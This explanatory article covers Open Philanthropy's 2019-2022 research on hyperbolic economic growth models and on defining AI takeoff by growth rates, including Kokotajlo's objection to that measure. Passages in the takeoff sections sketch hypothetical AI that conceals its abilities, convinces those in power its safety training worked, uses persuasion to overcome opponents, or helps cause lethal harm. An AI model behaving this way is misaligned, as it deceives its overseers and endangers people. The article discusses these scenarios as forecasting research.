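# Economic growth models and AI takeoff at Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2022

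## Background: economic growth, its acceleration, and why an AI funder studied it

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services that people produce. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, but for most of the ten thousand years before that it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Whether growth will stay near 3% or speed up again is an old question. Staff at Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, worked on it between 2019 and 2022 because they wanted to know whether artificial intelligence able to do people's work could push world growth to 30% a year or more, and whether anything in economics ruled that out.

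Three pieces of work came out of this. David Roodman built a statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE (2020), Tom Davidson wrote a long report on whether AI could bring much faster growth (2021), and Holden Karnofsky drew on both in the essay series "The Most Important Century" (2021). All three use a small amount of growth arithmetic.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines it equivalently as the world's population times its average income. GWP can therefore grow through a larger population or higher average income. Until about 1800, it grew almost entirely through population, since most people lived barely above subsistence. Roodman (2020),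 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000.

A growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold, which would take 89 years at 3%.

Davidson calls growth of 30% a year "explosive" and illustrates it by imagining past changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes; at that speed, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, which cost about $10,000 and ran for half an hour, went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken four years. The tenfold speed-up is an average, so some fields, such as fundamental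 physics, might go no faster than they do now. Davidson adds that such growth need not be good for anyone.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows by 3% every year grows exponentially. The yearly additions get bigger, but the percentage stays put, and so does the doubling time. Over the very long run the human economy has done something else: the percentage itself has risen. A short equation covers both cases:

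growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant that sets the general pace of growth, and B, the scale effect, determines how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B is 0, size has no effect on the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

The size of B matters less than one might think, because any value above 0 leads to the same strange place. Take 0.55, the figure that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time output doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.46 of the time, about 68% as long as the one before it. Suppose the first doubling takes a thousand years:

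| Doubling | Years if B = 0 | Years if B = 0.55 | Years if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 1,000 | 683 | 500 |
| Third | 1,000 | 467 | 250 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 319 | 125 |
| Tenth | 1,000 | 32 | 2 |
| All doublings together | no limit | 3,155 | 2,000 |

The last row is the problematic one, because doubling times that shrink by a fixed proportion add up to a finite total, here 1/(1 − 0.683), or about 3.15, times the first doubling time. With B at 0.55, the first ten doublings take 3,085 years and make output about a thousand times larger. The infinitely many doublings that follow must all fit into the remaining 70 years. Output therefore goes to infinity at the end of those 70 years, which is the singularity date.

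Calculus gives the same answer in closed form. If y is output and t is time, then dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), and starting from a level y₀ the solution reaches infinity at t = 1/(s·B·y₀^B). The growth rate is 1/(B × years left), so it rises tenfold whenever the remaining time shrinks to a tenth. On a curve with B = 0.55, growth passes 3% about 60 years before the singularity and 30% about 6 years before it. Growth is still explosive if a reader ignores the last few years of the curve because infinite output seems absurd.

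Exponential growth also passes any level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Roodman quotes the economist Robert Solow, who joked about the difference between passing any bound eventually and passing "any stated bound before Christmas."

Historical economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds in Roodman's data that growth in gross world product (GWP) first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, GWP doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The growth rate's first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and its second took about five hundred. Naively extrapolating this pattern suggests a third, from 3% to 30%, within decades.

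There are two reasons to be careful with the long-run record of accelerating growth. First, the early figures are so uncertain that Davidson allows that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. Second, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. Extrapolating from this recent, better-measured record gives annual growth of about 3% or less for the rest of the century, while extrapolating from the long-run record gives explosive growth.

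### Why growth might feed on itself

A curve that fits the data is more credible if there is a reason for it to fit, and the usual reason given here is that ideas are what economists call non-rival: one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Only so many people can use a plot of land or a drill bit at a time, but every farmer can use a better way of growing wheat, and the thousandth to adopt it takes nothing away from the first. Roodman illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's image of one man lighting his taper from another's without dimming it.

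If everybody can use every idea, a larger population benefits all its members because it has more ideas. Those ideas in turn let the population grow, so growth speeds up. Davidson illustrates this with a made-up example in which the population can double after every 100 new ideas, such as a farming technique or a custom that keeps people healthier. A small, poor population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first 100. The doubled population might need 1,000 years for the next 100, and the one after that 300. The wait should get shorter each time, though these figures shrink somewhat faster than the mechanism implies, since twice as many people should halve the wait rather than cut it to a third.

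Roodman applies a version of the argument to the whole economy. It starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which together yield one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would alone double output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. But technology has also doubled, and the better methods apply in both copies, so output doubles again and reaches 4. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, which adds 4 to each input. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output grows by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. Another round gives 1,764. If technology stays at 1 throughout, output follows the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

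The example contains two conditions that together make growth accelerate. First, the inputs are accumulable, meaning that their stock rises when output rises, because people can reinvest output in more machines, more research or (through more food) more people. Second, there are increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input, technology included, more than doubles output. If either condition is missing, growth may not accelerate.

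On Davidson's account, growth leveled off because of the demographic transition. In the late nineteenth century, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and capital and technology did not have increasing returns on their own. AI might restore the link between output and labor, because an economy could use its output to build machines that do the work of workers and researchers. Other economists explain the long-run record by a one-time change in methods of production around the industrial revolution. On their view, the earlier feedback between output and population is less useful for predicting the effects of AI.

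### Von Foerster's doomsday and Kremer's model

The hyperbolic curve is older than all of this growth theory. It became well known, or at least notorious, through *Doomsday* (1960), an article in *Science* about human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Population biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that creatures that can communicate form coalitions and become better at dealing with their surroundings as their numbers rise, until the whole population plays a single game against nature. They therefore let the growth rate increase with the number of people.

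They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve. The result was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

with the years counted down to 2026.87, give or take 5.5. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is simply in inverse proportion to the time remaining (in the terms used above, B is about 1). The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula with three fitted numbers and two thousand years to cover. A date of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the article's title names Friday the 13th. Roodman takes this as a sign that the three were joking, and it is hard to disagree; they also remark that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death."

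Their best argument for taking the curve seriously is that the projected date would have been fairly stable over the centuries. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population evidence available to him, could have placed doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But extended backward, the formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it must fail somewhere. There is also reason to doubt the 5.5-year margin of error. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone fitted such a curve in the age of the slide rule, and thinks they most likely chose the date somewhat informally and then estimated the rest of the formula. Population soon departed from the curve. By Roodman's figures, its growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

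The 1960 article lacked an economic mechanism, since "coalitions" is more of a metaphor than a model. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. In his model, the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it, and each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that whenever technology raises income above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level. Population can therefore grow only as fast as technology allows, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

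In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. Ideas cross borders, so the population that matters is everyone in contact with one another, which by now means the world. This is how he explains why small countries are often rich and large ones often poor. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it draws on inventions from at least as many, and it has the schooling and institutions to use them. His regressions, on population estimates going back a million years, broadly supported the prediction that the population growth rate was proportional to population size for most of history. The simple model does not fit recent decades, when population growth fell, so he added the assumption that people who become rich enough have fewer children.

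### The funder and its question

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2019 it recommended over $200 million in grants for work on very different causes: GiveWell's favored charities, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, scientific research, pandemic preparedness, the effective altruism movement and the risks of advanced AI.

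Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give each cause, and the largest division was between "near-termist" giving, which helps people or animals soon, and "long-termist" giving, which tries to improve the distant future. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky repeated an earlier statement that long-termist giving would quite possibly receive more than half of all available money. The case for spending on AI risk in particular depended on when AI would change the world, since work on its dangers is urgent if that is fifteen years away but can wait if it is a century or more away. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had already chosen to hold money in reserve, rather than expand its budgets, until it was surer of its priorities.

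Open Philanthropy responded by examining its own beliefs in writing. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a line of research called "worldview investigations," initially led by Nick Beckstead, which would lay out the arguments for and against the debatable views behind the grants, such as the view that there was a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. ("Transformative AI" was the funder's term for AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.) The work went slowly, and a year later Karnofsky reported that the team had dropped its other questions about AI to concentrate on whether there was a strong case for transformative AI within a couple of decades. It had three drafts under way and one new employee, Davidson. Karnofsky wrote that such questions were difficult because they drew on many fields but did not fit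 the methods of any, so the analysts had to learn several literatures in which they would never be truly expert.

Growth economics does not appear in either review. Roodman's model must have been in progress for some time before its first publication, dated June 15, 2020, but the funder's public plans do not reflect any work done on it in 2019. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed three public reports on AI timelines: Joseph Carlsmith's on the computing power of the brain, Ajeya Cotra's on when AI might match human abilities, and one by Davidson that approached the same question through analogies with past technologies. It then mentioned Roodman's paper separately, as something that "may help inform future funding priorities." The paper looks like a side project that turned out to be important. Others were already discussing the idea, however. In April 2019 the blogger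 Scott Alexander retold the von Foerster story in an essay, also released on the SSC Podcast (2019), and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Four people were at the center of the growth work. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and was chief executive of the latter; Davidson thanks him for prompting the report on explosive growth. Roodman was a senior adviser who specialized in critically examining bodies of evidence, such as whether prison reduces crime. *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) quotes Karnofsky calling him "the gold standard for in-depth quantitative research." Davidson was the new analyst. Cotra had studied computer science at Berkeley and joined in 2016 (Cotra, *AMA*), and she worked on AI and on how the funder should choose among causes.

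Cotra's draft, released in September 2020, made growth forecasts directly relevant to the budget. She defined transformative AI as AI that raises growth in gross world product (GWP) to 20% or 30% a year, and she thought it likely this century. Her forecast of AI was therefore also a forecast of economic growth, and economists had their own. If they had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, transformative AI would be unlikely to arrive before then, whatever computer scientists believed. Davidson studied the growth literature to find out whether the grounds were that strong. Several growth economists, including Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, commented on or reviewed his drafts.

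## How takeoff came to be defined by growth rates, and the objection to that measure

The idea of an AI "takeoff" is older than Open Philanthropy's interest in economic growth and at first had little to do with economics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a scenario in which one AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long this rise takes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

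### Transformative AI without a growth rate

World output could stay flat through all of that. Economics came in through a different term, "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy introduced to help it choose causes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) began by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in a given cause could compare with them. He thought most causes offered nothing comparable but AI might, so he defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

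That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of these ways:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that drives a transition on that scale.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
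- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

"Transformative AI" is a deliberately looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough, even if it did everything else badly. Karnofsky wanted the looser term partly because such limited systems could pose their own dangers. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, most of which would not require copying the whole human mind.

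The 2016 definition contains no growth rate, and its last condition need not involve output. A government that used AI to watch everyone might change history as much as the steam engine did without making anybody richer. The funder did insist that the change be large. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* distinguishes the term from "transformative technologies" and "4th industrial revolution", which in business talk usually refer to something much smaller.

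### Christiano's doublings

The economic definition of takeoff came from *Takeoff speeds*, a post on Christiano's blog (2018). He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in one year is growth of 100%, and doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1). He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41%).

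The four-year interval must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would be slow by definition, because if output doubles in one year and did not fall in the three years before, it has also at least doubled over all four years.

The test for a slow takeoff is easier to pass than it sounds. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. If one doubling takes a year, the one before it took about a year and a half when B is 0.55, two years when B is 1, and four years when B is 2. Any hyperbolic curve with B up to 2 therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though it has a singularity date. A fast takeoff needs a sharper acceleration. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over an interval four times as long. The industrial revolution did not meet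 this criterion. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when the estimates are least reliable.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually manage to make a somewhat worse version of a thing before the thing itself. He thought AI that could make the economy grow by, say, 50% a year would come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. He was arguing against the view that growth would go from 3% to 3,000% a year without spending time at rates like 30% in between.

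Yudkowsky did not think this described his view. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until an AI killed everyone, so growth of 3,000% would never appear in the statistics. He also doubted that a technology that is nearly as good has nearly as large an effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their usefulness in building technology, whereas engineers constantly select AI systems for usefulness, and what engineers select for tends to improve gradually. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether that reply is right.

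Christiano was interested in output only because he thought its growth was a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages. If takeoff is slow in his sense, weaker systems will have transformed the world before the most dangerous ones arrive, and governments will have had some warning. If takeoff is fast, the most dangerous systems may arrive in a world much like that of 2018.

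### From a tenfold acceleration to 30% a year

Cotra brought the two terms together in her 2020 draft. Starting from Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, she estimated that world growth had risen tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration, from the 2% to 3% of recent years, gives her figure of 20% to 30%. Her definition requires that the AI would have this effect if people used it wherever it was profitable, so a system could qualify even if regulators, habit or a lack of chips kept actual growth at 3%.

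The threshold that Davidson set for explosive growth is at the top of Cotra's range but has no such condition, because it applies to the growth that actually occurs. The numbers fit together as follows:

| Marker | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | 3% | 23 years |
| Eight-year doubling | 9% | 8 years |
| Four-year doubling, the mark of a slow takeoff | 19% | 4 years |
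| Transformative AI, lower figure | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Explosive growth, and transformative AI's upper figure | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Two-year doubling | 41% | 2 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

An economy that had just reached Cotra's lower figure would be in the middle of what Christiano calls a slow takeoff. It is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky describes. On Bostrom's scale it would count as moderate. Christiano has compared it to the industrial revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

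There were good reasons to move to growth rates. Nobody has data on machines that redesign themselves, but there are estimates of world output going back twelve thousand years and a large body of theory about why it grows. People who disagreed about takeoff could express their disagreement in numbers and, in principle, check later who had been right. One drawback was that the definition no longer covered surveillance and weapons unless they raised output. It also became harder to say what the AI itself had to contribute. The industrial revolution had many causes, and if growth rose tenfold while software remained about the same share of the economy as it is now, it would be unclear whether software had caused the increase.

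### Losing control before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the fullest case against the measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He started from the premise that AI forecasts should tell people who want to reduce the risk when they will lose most of their ability to do so, which he called the point of no return. It could be the day someone deploys an AI that its makers can't control, the day its training ends, or a stretch of years before either, in which people gradually lose their influence over the future.

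Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of growth, so neither is a direct sign of the other. After some delay, certain capabilities would raise world growth to a noticeably higher rate (Kokotajlo had in mind 9% a year or more), and certain capabilities would end human control of the future. Growth gives a reliable warning only if these are largely the same capabilities and the delays are similar, and he thought the burden of proof was on anyone who believed that. For the same reason, he disliked using the trend in output to predict AI, which he compared to predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extrapolating the Earth's temperature.

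He then gave reasons why the delays might differ. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Speeding up the whole economy may mean replacing a great many workers, which requires an AI that costs less than they do. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth its price as the power behind a political faction. Growth also requires people to design and test products, build factories and chip plants, and win customers from established firms. Conquest can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years.

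An AI with the wrong goals might not need to conquer anything. Suppose its safety training failed and only a small group of researchers suspect this. The AI has to convince those in power that the training worked and that its critics are paranoid, which plenty of respected people will probably believe already. Kokotajlo thought this would be much easier than accelerating the world economy. It is the most persuasive of his scenarios because the AI has to do so little.

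In other scenarios, people cause the damage. A company that dismisses the risks might use AI to win the public argument about them, or persuasion software might degrade public debate until societies can no longer handle problems like AI safety. Rival powers might hoard their best AI, so its effects never reach the market. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and Kokotajlo observed that dozens of actors could already do that, while none could speed up world growth. He also included Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules.

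He attached no probabilities to the items on this list, and a long list of possibilities can make an outcome look more likely than it is. He also granted that the point of no return might come at the same time as the acceleration or years after it. The possibilities he listed are enough to show that growth may be a poor warning, but showing that it probably would be requires knowing how the delays compare in practice. He turned to history for evidence on this.

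### The conquest precedent and the replies

European powers took over much of the world before world growth accelerated. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and on Kokotajlo's reading of Roodman's chart, growth really picked up around 1850. Someone in 1700 who was watching gross world product for signs of a major change would have missed the conquests, the change that mattered most to the Aztecs. If AI brings something like a faster industrial revolution, its equivalent of the conquests might also come before growth accelerates.

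In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700 in the places that mattered. The United Kingdom's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. The commenter suggested that, in a present-day equivalent, American output would double in 15 years and then again in 7 before everyone agreed that something new was going on.

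Kokotajlo conceded that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, since growth will presumably speed up there first, and that the industrial revolution now seemed weaker support for a gap between growth and loss of control. He kept his more general point that drastic changes could come early in the curve. The exchange improved on both starting positions. It suggests that someone looking at the right country in 1700 could have seen the warning, though it would have been hard to tell apart from recovery after earlier disasters.

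Christiano was not persuaded either. In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reported a conversation in which Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's reason was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms can use a system and get economic results in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This reply rightly addresses the length of the delay, but experience with earlier technologies counts against it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly reorganization, and that such technologies may at first reduce output and productivity. In 2020, neither side had much evidence on whether AI would be different.

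The objection applies less to Cotra's definition than to Christiano's. Her definition concerns the effect AI would have on growth if people used it wherever it was profitable, so delays in adoption don't affect it. Kokotajlo thought it much better than dating transformative AI to the first year in which GWP doubles. It still leaves out an AI that is good at politics or weapons but bad at most paid work.

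He separately objected to measuring the speed of takeoff by growth. He argued that people want a slow takeoff to provide certain conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risks, progress spread over many projects, and a world that is visibly changing fast. He proposed to call a takeoff slow to the extent that it meets these conditions. A takeoff could meet them without being slow by the growth measure, or be slow by that measure without meeting them.

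In one of Kokotajlo's examples, profitable AI products have already alarmed everyone when a dangerous system appears, but businesses are still years from adopting those products widely, and growth later leaps from 3% to 300%. Christiano's definition counts this as a fast takeoff despite the ample warning. In the other example, a government requisitions the country's main computing centers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon uses persuasion to overcome its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The definition counts this as a slow takeoff, even though the world lost control almost without notice. Kokotajlo admitted that his alternative has no precise criteria, so it can't be used to fit a curve or settle a bet.

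### What output statistics miss

Growth figures can also lag for an arithmetical reason. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. While the AI-driven part is small, it can grow very fast without much effect on the total. Suppose it is 1% of output and the rest grows at 3%. If the AI-driven part doubles every year, total growth climbs from about 4% in the first year to 10% in the fourth and 37% in the seventh, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in any single year. If the AI-driven part grows tenfold every year, total growth is 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and over 400% in the third. This would be a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though the AI-driven part grew at a steady rate.

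Price indexes create a further difficulty, because real output depends on comparing prices over time, and the price of a basket of goods can hide very large changes. For example, half the cost of a fixed $100 basket might go on things AI can make more cheaply. If AI makes these ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and if it makes them ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs a little over $50. A thousandfold difference in how far AI cuts those prices changes the measured result by about 10%. Statisticians update their baskets, but if people spend a shrinking share of their income on the cheap goods, further price cuts still count for less and less.

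On LessWrong, readers of Davidson's 2021 report took the point further. One imagined an AI that improves itself on a modest amount of computing power, conceals its abilities, and gets a biotechnology company to make something lethal, all without any purchase large enough to matter to the economy. Alternatively, the AI first earns a huge fortune and buys what it needs. Which route the AI finds quicker determines whether there is explosive growth or none, but the outcome for humanity is the same. Another reader compared AI to nuclear fission, which nobody in 1880 could have foreseen from the growth of dynamite production. Someone replied that this is a bad comparison because the atomic bomb depended on a peculiarity of physics, while AI research builds gradually on earlier ideas. This is essentially the old argument about chimpanzees, which growth statistics can't settle in advance.

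### From output to tasks

Davidson then stopped using growth rates to define takeoff. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published his long report on takeoff speeds, which drew on feedback from Kokotajlo, Christiano and others. The report measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson had also considered the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, but rejected this measure because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept their effect on output small or delayed it.

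"Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they gave it priority. "Automate" means that there are enough computer chips to run a replacement for every person doing the task. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He admitted that the 20% was fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving vehicles might meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labor, so automating 20% of that work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. By the end point, he thought, AI could very likely disempower humanity for good if it wanted to. Bostrom's takeoff, from human level to superintelligence, begins only around that point, and Davidson guessed that it would take less than a year.

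To estimate the length of takeoff, Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI, where effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was possible. He said the evidence for this was thin. He guessed that two more improvements the size of the one between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 might cover the distance, which suggested a factor of about 100,000. Comparing brain sizes and intelligence among people suggested a factor of about 100.

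For the speed, he added up growth in spending on training, improvements in chips and improvements in algorithms. A simple calculation gave a tenfold increase in effective compute every two years, and so a takeoff of eight years. Modeling human investment in more detail lengthened this to about twelve, and letting AI do part of the research and raise output shortened it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions, which brought the median down to about three years. His own estimates were more spread out, because he allowed for sudden advances and for delays that the model left out:

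| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Model | Davidson's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The model still uses growth economics to estimate how much automation raises output. If AI takes over a share x of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Davidson's best guess was that unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks would raise output by at most the cube of that factor. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by between 2 and 8. Higher output pays for more chips and larger training runs, which automate more tasks. The model can predict when growth will reach 30%, but it no longer uses that figure to define the end of takeoff.

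This answers the objection about slow adoption better than the objection about loss of control. Davidson acknowledged that the model can't predict when an AI will understand its own situation or become superhuman at persuasion, and Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on abilities like these. The new measure is also much harder to estimate than a growth rate, because no statistical office tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and new tasks keep appearing in the economy. Davidson inferred that the share was below 1% in 2023 from estimates that put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, a method that didn't allow a much more precise figure.

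### From tasks to software

By 2025 Davidson had moved to Forethought, a research organization, and turned his attention to progress in AI itself. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Daniel Eth considered AI systems that can do all of AI research on their own, from choosing the questions to testing the results. They asked whether software progress would then speed up or run into diminishing returns. They concluded from the available evidence that the feedback from better AI to faster software progress could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

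The same hyperbolic equation can describe software efficiency instead of output. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of systems that can run. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that software efficiency had doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Any figure above 1 produces acceleration, because the number of AI researchers then grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. At 1.25, B is 0.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 87% as long as the one before. Davidson regarded the data behind the 1.25 as very uncertain, and this simple version ignores researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which might slow progress.

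*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software loop, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it expands chip production. Expanding chip production means building and equipping factories, which counts as output straight away. Better software needs no new factories, so a software loop could go a long way inside one company before it visibly affected world output.

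## The historical data: how world output since 10,000 BCE was estimated

All figures for world output before the twentieth century are later reconstructions. Roodman calculated his by multiplying estimates of world population and average income for each date. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people and an average income of $400 a year, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It has 36 data points, 22 of them from 1500 or earlier. The spreadsheet is in Roodman's archive of code and data, so anyone can trace a figure to its source.

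### Income per person

Most of the income figures come originally from Angus Maddison, a British economist who estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for increasingly frequent dates after that. He also estimated that bare subsistence cost about $400 a year. Roodman assumed that people lived at this level in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and filled the gaps between Maddison's dates himself.

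| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | World output (billions) | Origin of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | Assumed subsistence |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 | Interpolated |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | Maddison |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | Maddison |
| 1300 | 360 | 551 | 198 | Interpolated |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | Maddison |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | Maddison |
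| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | Maddison, extended with recent growth rates |

Roodman interpolated income between two known dates by assuming that it changes by the same percentage each time population doubles. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population rose 42-fold, or 5.4 doublings, and income rose from $400 to $467, so each doubling raised income by 2.9%. Population had doubled about 3.6 times by 1000 BCE, which gives the $444 in the table. The income column adds almost no information to the population column for these ten thousand years, because every growth rate in the output series is the population growth rate multiplied by 1.04.

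Up to 1500, growth in the world output series mostly reflects population growth. Population grew 110-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1500, while income per person grew by 56%. Of the 22 income figures for that period, three come from Maddison, one is the subsistence assumption and 18 are interpolations. This method can get the direction of income changes wrong. Historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer, and in Roodman's separate series for France, which draws on records such as the wages of workers at Chartres Cathedral, income rises by a quarter between 1300 and 1400. In the world series, income falls over that century because population fell.

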